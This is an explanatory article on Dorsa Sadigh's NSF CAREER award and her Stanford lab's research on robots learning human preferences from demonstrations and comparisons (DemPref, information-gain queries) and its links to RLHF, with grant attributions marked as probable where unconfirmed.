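# Dorsa Sadigh's NSF CAREER Award and Robots That Learn Human Preferences

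## What is the award, and what do the public records show?

Dorsa Sadigh is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering at Stanford University, where she runs ILIAD, a lab that studies how robots can learn from people and work alongside them. She finished her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017. *Dorsa Sadigh*, her profile at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) among her honours. In the years around that award, much of her lab's work dealt with how a robot can learn what a person wants from it when the person cannot state it explicitly.

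CAREER is NSF's name for its Faculty Early Career Development grants, which it offers across all its fields. UMBC, a public university in Maryland, describes them as the agency's most prestigious awards for early-career faculty. Georgia Tech (2023) says the grants last five years and are highly competitive. Unlike many research grants, they include a teaching component. NSF wants recipients who can be role models in both education and research, and it expects the work to lay the foundation for a career that combines the two.

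Stanford's ILIAD lab announced Sadigh's award on its news page on 22 January 2020, in one line that gave no grant number, title or amount. The grant number is probably 1941722. NSF's public repository of papers from its grants lists an article from the lab, *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, under that number, but the listing doesn't include the word CAREER. The award's title, start and end dates, amount and abstract are unconfirmed.

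In 2025 Sadigh also received a Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, for which several federal agencies nominate candidates. NSF is a plausible nominator because its current rulebook for the CAREER grant, *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)*, also covers the presidential award. But Sadigh also holds a young-investigator award from the Office of Naval Research, and it is unclear which agency nominated her.

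### Why a robot's goal is hard to write down

*Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023), a Future of Life Institute web page about another of Sadigh's grants, gives the example of passengers who may disagree about how cautiously a self-driving car should drive. Most people have an opinion on this, but very few could turn it into code. A rule never to come within ten metres of another vehicle would leave the car stuck at a busy on-ramp, while a rule to minimise journey time would make it cut in on other drivers. Passengers want some trade-off between speed and space, but they don't think of it as a number.

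A reward function is a rule that expresses the exchange rate in numbers. It scores a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions the car goes through in one attempt at a task, such as merging onto a motorway. A higher score means the car's behaviour is closer to what the person wants.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the article that NSF lists under 1941722, use a simple and standard kind of reward function. Designers first pick a handful of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. For a simulated driving task, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, picked distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other car. Each feature then gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

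R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values summed over the whole drive, and ω is the list of weights. Since the designers supply the features, learning what someone wants means learning ω.

An invented example shows how the weights can change which merge a passenger prefers. Each merge is rated from 0 to 1 on speed and on the gap to the nearest car. Merge A is fast and tight (speed 0.9, gap 0.2), and merge B is slower and roomier (speed 0.5, gap 0.8). A passenger in a hurry, who puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on the gap, scores A at 0.76 and B at 0.56. A nervous passenger, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, scores A at 0.41 and B at 0.71. If a passenger's complaint is jerky braking and braking isn't one of the features, no choice of weights can express it.

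Real people also differ in this way, though less neatly. Biyik and colleagues told ten people that the goal was safe and efficient driving, then had them compare simulated drives. Most ended up with similar weights, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed.

Asking people to score each drive is a poor way to find the weights, because people cannot always put a reliable number on a robot's action, as NSF notes in its abstract for another of Sadigh's grants. The older alternative is a demonstration, a trajectory a person produces to show the robot what to do. The person might drive the car, steer a robot arm by remote control, or take hold of the arm and move it by hand. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

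Demonstrations carry a lot of information about the style and timing of a movement, but they have limits. Bıyık and colleagues describe someone who teaches a car to merge by merging in front of a few different vehicles. When the car later meets an aggressive driver, unlike any in the demonstrations, it copies what it saw and crashes. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. And many people cannot give a good demonstration with a robot arm that has many joints.

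Answering a preference query is easier than giving a demonstration. The robot generates two or more trajectories, and the person watches them and picks a favourite. The nervous passenger can choose between two trajectories without knowing what a weight is or being able to drive. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, much less than a demonstration does. DemPref, the method in the article, starts from demonstrations and refines the result with preference queries.

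### The grants around it

Sadigh had funding for this line of research before the CAREER award. The earliest grant described here came from a private funder, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. In July 2018, the institute announced ten grants, paid for by a donation from Elon Musk. Conn (2018) reports in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that Sadigh's grant was $250,000 and that only two were larger, at $276,000 each. The grants were for research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, and Sadigh said at the time that models of human preferences could help such systems work with people safely.

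*Risk-Aware Planning and Control for Safety-Critical Human-CPS*, a public page on CPS-VO, summarizes her later NSF grant on risk. CPS-VO is a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machines.

| Funder and number | Dates | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, RFP2-000 | Announced July 2018 | $250,000 | Learn the differing preferences of a mixed group of people from comparisons, and analyse how robust the resulting models are |
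| NSF 1849952 | 1 June 2019 to 30 November 2021 | $175,000 | Learn people's preferences from comparisons and rankings, and plan robot behaviour around them |
| NSF 1941722 (probably the CAREER award) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| NSF 2218760 | 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2025 | Unconfirmed | Plan and control machines that work close to people, taking account of risk |

The dates are further evidence that 1941722 is the CAREER award. CAREER grants run for five years, which rules out 1849952, a thirty-month grant, and 2218760, a three-year grant. The first two digits of those numbers also match their years. NSF assigns 1849952 to its 2018 fiscal year, and 2218760 began in 2022, so a number starting with 19 fits a proposal from 2019 and an award in January 2020. This evidence is good but circumstantial. An NSF page listing 1941722 as a CAREER award would confirm it.

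Grant 1849952 is the one most easily confused with the CAREER award, because its subject is what Sadigh's lab is known for. The abstract lists two aims. The first is to develop efficient algorithms that use comparisons and rankings to learn "probabilistic mixture models" of how people want a robot to behave. A mixture model allows for several kinds of people with different reward functions, such as a hurried passenger and a nervous one, when a single average would suit neither. The second aim is to build planning algorithms that use those preferences, especially for shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a machine together. According to NSF, the algorithms need to be efficient because people's time is expensive and robotics lacks the huge labelled datasets that other kinds of machine learning rely on.

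The first of those aims is very close to work the Future of Life Institute had agreed to fund a year earlier, which also involved learning a mixture of reward functions by asking a varied group of people for comparisons. The institute's grant also covers safety-critical situations in which people act in ways the learned reward function does not explain, either because there was too little data or because the function had the wrong structure. The NSF award instead covers planning and shared control. A paper on learning preferences from comparisons could accurately credit either grant, or both.

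The 2022 grant focuses instead on risk. According to CPS-VO, its three aims are to develop planning algorithms that account for risk and are computationally practical, a model of how people respond to risk, and methods for interactions among several risk-aware agents. Sadigh planned to test the algorithms with human subjects, on systems such as autonomous cars and quadcopters. The abstract does not mention preference queries.

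### Which papers credit which grant

DemPref appeared twice, and the funding differs between the two versions. NSF's repository lists the 2019 conference paper by Palan and colleagues, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, under 1849952. In the longer journal article, Bıyık and colleagues thank three sources: 1849952, 1941722 and the Future of Life Institute, whose grant they identify as RFP2-000. (The institute's 2018 round was its second, which fits the label.)

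The repository entry for the journal article lists only one of the three awards, 1941722, so anyone who relied on it would credit the whole article to that award. The acknowledgments are the better guide here, and they show that more than one award funded the work.

Sadigh's lab has also credited 1941722 together with another NSF grant, 2006388. NSF describes the project funded by 2006388 as a study of conventions between people and robots, the shared habits that might let someone with a disability steer a complicated feeding arm with a few simple inputs. The probable CAREER award therefore appears alongside work on preferences and on how people and robots adapt to each other.

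By 2024, the credits had shifted to other grants. That year, Biyik and colleagues published a paper on generating preference queries in batches, so that people do not have to wait for the robot to compute each new question. The topic follows directly from DemPref, but they do not list grant 1941722. They thank two other NSF grants, 2218760 and 2125511, along with three military research funders and Ford. The abstract for 2218760 is about risk, so researchers evidently do not match papers to grants by the wording of an abstract. Much of the lab's later work is credited to 2218760. NSF's repository lists 22 items under that grant, at least 15 of them with Sadigh as an author.

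An acknowledgment shows that a grant supported a piece of work, but not how much of the work the grant paid for. It gives no amounts, so a grant that covered a student's salary for two years looks the same as one that covered a plane ticket.

Stanford ILIAD announced on 30 April 2019 that a conference had accepted the first DemPref paper. NSF's repository credits grant 1849952 for the paper, but that grant began on 1 June. The researchers must have done most of the work before then, and the money probably went towards finishing and presenting the paper, or towards later work.

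The journal article raises the same difficulty for 1941722. Bıyık and colleagues note that parts of the article had already appeared at two conferences in 2019, and the lab knew of the second acceptance by 11 September of that year, four months before it announced the CAREER award. The lab released the combined article on 25 June 2020, and *The International Journal of Robotics Research* accepted it in August 2021. If 1941722 is the CAREER award, it most likely contributed to DemPref in that later period, when Bıyık and colleagues were combining the two earlier papers, extending them and revising the result.

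## How does a robot learn what a person wants from comparisons?

DemPref builds on a method from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), in which people saw pairs of trajectories and chose the one they preferred. The method used a new way to compose each pair. From the continuous range of motions a car could physically carry out among other moving vehicles, the algorithm looked for the pair whose answer would rule out the most candidate reward functions. On a driving task, it converged on the right reward function faster than versions that did not choose or compose their own questions.

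The DemPref journal article keeps this framework but starts with demonstrations and changes the rule for choosing questions. A person first gives one or more demonstrations, which the robot uses to form a rough belief about the weights in the reward function. The robot then asks questions, updating its belief after each answer, until no remaining question is worth the person's time.

### What one answer tells the robot

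The robot's belief about the weights, written b(ω), assigns a probability to every possible list of weights. The method limits the overall size of the weights by requiring the vector ω to have a length of at most 1. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, justify this limit by noting that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change a person's preferences.

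Each answer should shift the belief towards weights that would explain it. How far it should shift depends on how often people pick the trajectory they like less, which can happen through a slip or because the two are hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard model of such errors, the softmax:

P(q = ξₖ | Q, ω) = exp(R(ξₖ)) / Σ exp(R(ξ))

Here Q is the query, q is the trajectory the person picks, and the sum runs over all the trajectories in Q. The better a trajectory scores under the person's weights, the more likely the person is to pick it. For a query with two trajectories, A and B, the formula reduces to

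P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis that restates the theory, notes that statisticians call this version the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward. If A and B have the same reward, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's reward is 2 units higher, the person picks A 88% of the time, and if it is 4 units higher, 98% of the time.

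Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

bᵢ₊₁(ω) ∝ P(qᵢ | Qᵢ, ω) · bᵢ(ω)

The robot multiplies the old probability of each list of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible types of passenger. A "cautious" passenger prefers trajectory A by 2 units, and a "hasty" passenger prefers B by 2 units. The robot starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5, and the passenger picks A. A cautious passenger would do that with probability 0.88 and a hasty one with probability 0.12. Multiplying these by 0.5 gives 0.44 and 0.06, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.88 that the passenger is cautious. One answer can't establish the passenger's type for certain, because a hasty passenger would still pick A about one time in eight.

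The update also treats each answer as independent of the earlier ones. If the robot repeated the question and got A again, the probability of "cautious" would rise to 0.98. That is probably too high, because someone who misjudged a pair of trajectories once may well misjudge it the same way again.

Real weights have infinitely many possible values, and soon no simple formula can describe the robot's belief about them. The robot therefore works with a sample of candidate weights, drawn with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This algorithm is a random walk that visits each region of the possible weights in proportion to its probability.

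### How demonstrations set the starting belief

Without demonstrations, the robot would start by treating every permitted list of weights as equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, the first DemPref paper, explains that methods using only comparisons take a long time to find the rough region where the right weights lie, though they work quickly once they are there. A demonstration is a more efficient way to find that region.

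DemPref assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories that score well under their own weights. The starting belief is

b₀(ω) ∝ exp(β ω · Σ Φ(ξᴰ)) · P(ω)

where the sum adds up the features of all the demonstrations ξᴰ, and P(ω) is the belief before any of them. The number β says how far to trust the demonstrations. At β = 0 the robot ignores them. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02, while the softmax for preference queries has an implicit value of 1, so they gave a demonstration's score only a fiftieth of the weight.

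If a demonstration scores 20 units higher under the "cautious" weights than under the "hasty" ones, it moves "cautious" from 0.5 to 0.60. An answer of A to the earlier query would then take it to 0.92. (The formula is a simplification. The constant that makes the probabilities of all possible demonstrations add up to 1 generally depends on ω too, and DemPref leaves it out.)

### Volume removal and its flaw

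Ideally, the robot would plan a whole series of questions, each depending on the answers before it. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. The robot instead works greedily, looking only for the best question to ask next.

The 2017 method chose that question by volume removal. Before rescaling, each answer shrinks the total probability in the belief, and the "volume" is the amount that disappears. The robot looks for the query Q that maximises the expected loss:

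E_q E_ω [1 − P(q | Q, ω)]

This equals 1 − Σ p(q)², where p(q) is the robot's probability for answer q, averaged over its belief. The score is highest when every answer is equally likely, which gives 0.5 for a query with two trajectories. That sounds sensible, because there is little point in asking a question whose answer is easy to predict.

But the answer to a query can also be unpredictable because the query is meaningless. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query showing the same trajectory twice always gets the maximum score. The person can only guess, so each answer has probability one half whatever the weights are.

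Volume removal measures only the total probability removed, not how much each candidate loses. The cautious and hasty passengers show why this is a problem. After an answer of A to the useful query, their unscaled probabilities are 0.44 and 0.06, so a volume of 0.5 has been removed. After either answer to the meaningless query, they are 0.25 and 0.25. The same volume has been removed, but equally from both candidates, so rescaling restores the original belief.

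Queries that compare two slightly different trajectories have almost the same problem. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. A simple way to halve the range is to ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but hardly anyone could tell those speeds apart.

Given this flaw, it is surprising that volume removal worked at all. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes its success to imperfect optimisation. The search for the best query tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a query that scores better than similar queries but not better than all others. These local optima are often more informative than the true optimum, so better search software would have made the method worse.

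The first DemPref paper had already addressed uninformative queries with a different method, called iterated correction. The robot shows the person's demonstration beside two new trajectories, and the person ranks all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next round. This guarantees at least one reasonable option in each query but does not change the scoring rule.

### Information gain

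*Asking Easy Questions* changed the rule itself, and the journal article adopts the change. The new rule uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The robot picks the query that is expected to reduce the entropy of its belief about the weights the most:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E_q [H(ω | q, Q)]

The same quantity can be written the other way round:

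I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω [H(q | ω, Q)]

In this second version, the first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights, which is high when the person would find the choice hard. A good query is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. No separate bonus for easy questions is needed, because hard questions get noisy answers, which carry little information.

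For the useful query in the example, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the passenger's is 0.53 bits, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. When the two trajectories are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. The table compares the two rules on four possible queries, assuming both passengers are equally likely at the start.

| Query | Chance of A if cautious | Chance of A if hasty | Volume removal score | Expected information gain |
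|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prefers A by 2 units, hasty prefers B by 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Cautious prefers A by 0.2 units, hasty prefers B by 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 bits |
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Both prefer A by 2 units | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly marks down the last query, where the robot can guess the answer. It can't separate the other three.

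Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal because both rules use the same probabilities for the same sample of weights. To speed up the search in their experiments comparing the two, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random queries in advance and scored every one.

Switching to information gain meant losing a mathematical guarantee. Sadigh and colleagues had proved that greedy volume removal comes close to the best possible series of questions, as measured by the volume removed. *Asking Easy Questions* stated a similar theorem for information gain, but the journal article withdraws it because the necessary property, a form of diminishing returns, fails when each question depends on earlier answers. The loss is smaller than it sounds, since the guarantee for volume removal concerns only volume, and a robot can remove plenty of volume without learning anything.

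### Letting people answer "About Equal"

So far the person has had to pick a winner even when the trajectories look the same. Bıyık and colleagues also tested a version with a third answer, "About Equal". It needs one more number, δ, which stands for the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 0, a person never answers "About Equal" and the model reduces to the original one. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the chance of that answer is 46% when the two trajectories are identical and 22% when one is 2 units better.

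A definite answer is now stronger evidence of what the person wants, because people who are unsure can respond another way. In the example, answering A would raise the probability of "cautious" to 0.94 instead of 0.88, and the query's expected gain rises from 0.47 to 0.52 bits. The third answer also keeps the meaningless query from being the best choice under volume removal, since identical trajectories no longer make all the answers equally likely. But the margin can be small, as it is here, where the useful query scores 0.648 and the meaningless one 0.642.

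People presumably differ in how small a difference they notice. The article's appendix shows how a robot can learn this threshold, δ, along with the weights, though this takes more computation.

### When to ask, and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that demonstrations should come before queries because this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration doesn't depend on what the robot already believes, so it adds the same information to the total whenever it arrives. Queries do depend on those beliefs, so a robot that has seen the demonstration can ask about whatever is still unclear. If it asks first, it may ask about things the demonstration would have shown anyway.

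The argument is solid for a single query. For a longer series, the proof assumes that choosing the best question at each step also produces the best total, which greedy choice doesn't guarantee. Putting demonstrations first is still sensible, but the theorem supports it less firmly than its wording suggests.

The stopping rule gives each query a cost, c(Q), and the robot looks for the query with the largest value of

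I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q)

If even the best query has a negative value after subtracting its cost, the robot stops asking. The cost could reflect the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. In one set of experiments, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to queries whose two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, reasoning that such comparisons are easier to interpret.

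Suppose the robot subtracts a penalty of 0.3 bits from each question's expected gain to account for the passenger's effort. The first query is worth asking because its expected gain is 0.47 bits. Once the passenger has picked A, asking it again would gain only 0.21 bits on average, so if the robot has no better query it stops, with the probability of "cautious" at 0.88. A designer who thought that too uncertain would have to set a lower penalty. Choosing the penalty is hard because it means measuring someone's patience in bits, and the theory doesn't help with that. For their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users.

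They also prove that this is the best time to stop, but in the proof they add up the value of a list of questions chosen in advance. If the second question can depend on the first answer, a pair of questions could in principle be worth asking even when neither is worth asking alone.

### What the method takes for granted

Everything above depends on the features that the designers chose, and extra queries won't reveal one that they left out.

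The method also assumes a model of human error. Under the softmax, the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward, and the basic version applies the same formula to everyone, so the robot would trust a careless person's answers too much. *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that the accuracy of this model limits the whole approach, and names fitting it to each user as future work. An inaccurate model harms the choice of questions as well as the updates, because information gain uses the same model to judge which queries a person will find easy.

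DemPref also assumes that all the answers come from one reward function. When several people with different tastes answer, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to tell their reward functions apart. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* deals with this by asking people to rank more than two trajectories at a time.

Sadigh's group has also relaxed the assumption that reward is a weighted sum. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the player. The natural features are the speed and angle of the shot. A weighted sum of those two is always highest at an extreme, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle of the range. To keep using a weighted sum, the designers would need many more features, such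 as the distance from the ball to each target.

A Gaussian process can model the reward without assuming that it is a weighted sum of features. It is a probability distribution over functions, and the version in the paper assumes that trajectories with similar features earn similar rewards. Each comparison raises or lowers the estimated reward around the trajectories the person saw, so the learned function can have peaks anywhere. The model therefore needs only speed and angle as features. The robot still chooses its queries by information gain, but the calculation is harder because the robot can no longer sample a short list of weights.

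Designers still have to choose the features and keep their number small so that the computation remains practical. The mini-golf robot learned from comparisons alone, and Bıyık and colleagues warn in the DemPref article that adding demonstrations to the Gaussian-process version might be difficult.

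## How well did the method work, and what has later research kept?

Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref on both real people and simulated users, which are programs that answer queries according to a known list of weights. Researchers can therefore check the learned weights against the true ones. But simulated users make mistakes according to the same softmax formula that the robot assumes, so only tests with real people can show whether that formula fits human answers.

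### Tests with people

In the first study, 15 people trained a Fetch, a mobile robot with a jointed arm. The arm had to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot in two ways. For inverse reinforcement learning, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 preference queries. The researchers then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward function and ran the resulting behavior on the real arm, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

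Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for training a robot in the future. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.05, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the two systems were equal). Many people had struggled to steer the arm. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the block.

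Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so participants waited roughly eleven minutes for 15 queries, and several complained. One also found the queries hard to understand. This version of DemPref still chose its queries by volume removal.

A second study compared volume removal with information gain. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 worked with the physical Fetch arm. In each task they answered 15 queries from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. After each query, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart. In the simulated tasks, they also watched two final trajectories, one for each set of learned weights.

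| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) |
| Options people couldn't tell apart | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.05) | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.005) | No significant difference reported |
| Final trajectory | Information gain preferred (p < 0.05) | Information gain preferred (p < 0.05) | Not tested, because computing it would take too long |

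The result on ease is the strongest, since it held in all three tasks. The result on final trajectories is weaker because participants rated their agreement with a statement that the information-gain trajectory suited them better, and people tend to agree with such statements. Participants had also ranked the features in plain language beforehand to encourage consistent answers, and the owner of a new robot might not do that.

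Bıyık and colleagues tested the finished method, which combines a demonstration with information gain, only on simulated users. Of the two studies with people, the first combined a demonstration with volume removal, and the second used information gain without a demonstration.

### Tests with simulated users

In simulation, DemPref learned as much from one demonstration and ten queries as the version without demonstrations learned from 30 queries in the driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a Fetch arm. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the Fetch task, DemPref learned more slowly from three than from one, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the poorer quality of demonstrations there. A bad demonstration moves the starting belief away from the person's true preferences, and the queries then have to correct that error.

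Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not "About Equal" was an allowed answer. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

Giving the demonstration before the queries was slightly but consistently better than giving it afterwards. The stopping rule came close to the best possible balance between the information gained and the burden of the queries. The researchers measured that burden with their own formula, so the result doesn't show that a person would have wanted to stop at the same point.

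### Slow queries and misleading questions

The 2024 paper on batches was partly a response to the complaints about waiting. When Biyik and colleagues generated queries one at a time, each took from 36 seconds for driving to 146 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. In batches of ten, the average fell to about 3 seconds per query, though part of the time saved came from picking queries from a prepared list instead of composing new ones. But the robot can't use the answer to one query to choose another in the same batch, so it might ask nearly the same thing ten times. To prevent this, their best method favours sets of queries that are individually informative and different from one another.

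A question can also be easy to answer but give the person the wrong impression of what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm putting away dishes. It has already learned to stack them, but not how high to carry them. An informative query might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The person can easily choose, but may conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

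Their solution is to have the robot also consider what the person will infer from its questions. It looks for the query with the highest value of

I(ω; q | Q) + λ · b_H(z*)

The first term is the usual information gain. In the second term, z* is a summary of what the robot has learned and how sure it is, and b_H(z*) is how strongly the person would believe that summary after seeing the query. λ sets the weight of the second term. In the dishes example, the robot would now show two trajectories that both stack the dishes, with one carrying them higher than the other.

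Habibian and colleagues ran two in-person studies with ten people each. In the first, participants saw no significant difference between what the two robots had learned (p = 0.233), but they found the new robot's questions easier and more revealing. In the second, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to stack dishes by itself. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions, but participants answered all twelve questions from the information-gain robot and about six from the new robot before stopping.

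The samples are small, but the gap is wide. With DemPref's stopping rule, people would answer fewer of those questions, but they still wouldn't know whether to trust the robot when it stopped asking. The DemPref article lists this problem among its limitations, and Losey co-wrote both papers.

### Learning behaviour instead of weights

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) questions whether maximising information gain is the right goal. Maximising it means trying to learn every weight precisely, although many different lists of weights lead to the same behaviour. For example, a car that will only drive on motorways doesn't need to learn how much space its passenger wants it to leave around cyclists. A method that maximises information gain could still ask several questions about cyclists, though the answers would never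 affect a journey.

Under their alternative, the designer first chooses a measure, f, of how alike two reward functions are in practice. It might measure whether they rank the same trajectories in the same order. The robot then looks for the query that maximises

E_q E_{ω,ω′} [f(R_ω, R_ω′)]

Here ω and ω′ are two lists of weights drawn from the belief the robot would hold after answer q. A good query leaves candidate lists that imply similar behaviour, even if their weights differ. Once they all imply the same behaviour, further questions are pointless. Information gain is the special case in which f measures only how certain the robot is about the weights.

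Ellis and colleagues compared the two approaches in three settings. The first was an artificial problem with 15 features. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers applied the learned reward to a different make of arm. In the third, which was about writing quality, the queries used Reddit comments on veterinary questions and the test used comments about philosophy. The new rule did better in all three, by up to 85%.

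The argument for the new rule is convincing, but the tests favour the rule. All the answers came from simulated users. The scores used the same measures of similarity that the rule is designed to maximise, and every test moved the reward function to a new setting, where information gain is at its weakest. Choosing f is also harder than it seems. On the Reddit task, a version designed to predict people's answers matched the true ranking of comments better than the version designed to match that ranking.

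### The link to language models

Developers now train language models on human comparisons too, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The approach predates the 2020 announcement of Sadigh's CAREER award. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. They fitted a neural network to these comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry model as DemPref. The network served as the reward function, and the agent learned by trial and error to score well on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014.

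Preference training therefore did not begin with the award. The DemPref work mainly addresses the narrower problem of how to choose the questions. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, found that it made results worse on some tasks, and left for future work the option of choosing queries by the expected value of their information. Information gain is a rule of that kind, but DemPref applies it to a handful of weights, and a neural network has far more.

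Sadigh's lab later turned to neural networks as well. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) argue that reward functions built from a few chosen features are too simple for realistic robot tasks. They also write that active learning is not significantly more efficient than random queries in practice. The evidence on this is mixed. One of the two papers they cite for this claim is about answering questions about images, and random queries did poorly in the simulations by Biyik and colleagues. In Hejna and Sadigh's own tests, choosing queries by disagreement helped on some tasks and made no difference on others.

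Their main idea is to first train a reward network on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, such as opening a window, so that it needs only a few new answers to adapt to opening a door. On a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, this generally performed as well as an earlier method while using a twentieth as many queries. The earlier method needed up to 50,000 queries on some tasks, far more than anyone would answer.

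When Hejna and Sadigh tried this with people, participants again had trouble telling the options apart, and those in the queries on which the networks disagreed most often looked identical to them. The researchers let people skip hard queries and used a larger share of random ones. They recommend considering how easy a query is to answer in future work, as information gain was meant to do in the simpler setting. They credit three of Sadigh's NSF grants in the paper (1849952, 1941722 and 2218760).

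### Dropping the reward function

A year later, *Contrastive Preference Learning*, by a larger group that included Sadigh, did away with the learned reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) object to the usual assumption in RLHF that people prefer the clip with more reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, and it doesn't get there in either of two clips. In one it walks towards the door, and in the other it walks away. Both clips contain zero reward, yet people would prefer the first.

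Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse the robot's actions were than the best ones available, rather than by total reward. The two measures can rank clips differently when the clips show only part of a task. This matters less for DemPref because it compares complete trajectories. If two attempts start from the same place and run to the end of the task, the one with more reward also has less regret.

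The regret model also makes the training simpler. A robot's policy, π, gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. Under a standard assumption about what an ideal policy looks like, an action's probability under that policy shows how good the action is. The researchers can therefore put the policy directly into the softmax formula, in place of the reward:

P(A) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)))

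S(ξ) = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the situations sₜ and actions aₜ in a clip, where γ gives later steps less weight and α sets the scale. Training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the choices people made, without a separate reward function or a trial-and-error stage. On simulated manipulation tasks, the method matched earlier ones that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks.

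The method keeps DemPref's comparisons and softmax, but it learns from a fixed set of answers, so the robot no longer chooses what to ask. The paper lists award 1941722 among its many funding sources. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses almost the same formula to compare whole trajectories, but without γ. It also learns from stored pairs, and it accepts comparisons of single moments, which can be easier to collect.

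### What does a preference mean?

The regret model builds on research published in final form as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, co-wrote both that paper and *Contrastive Preference Learning*. He now leads a $599,969 NSF project (grant 2437426) on what human preferences mean for AI alignment, which runs from September 2025 to August 2028.

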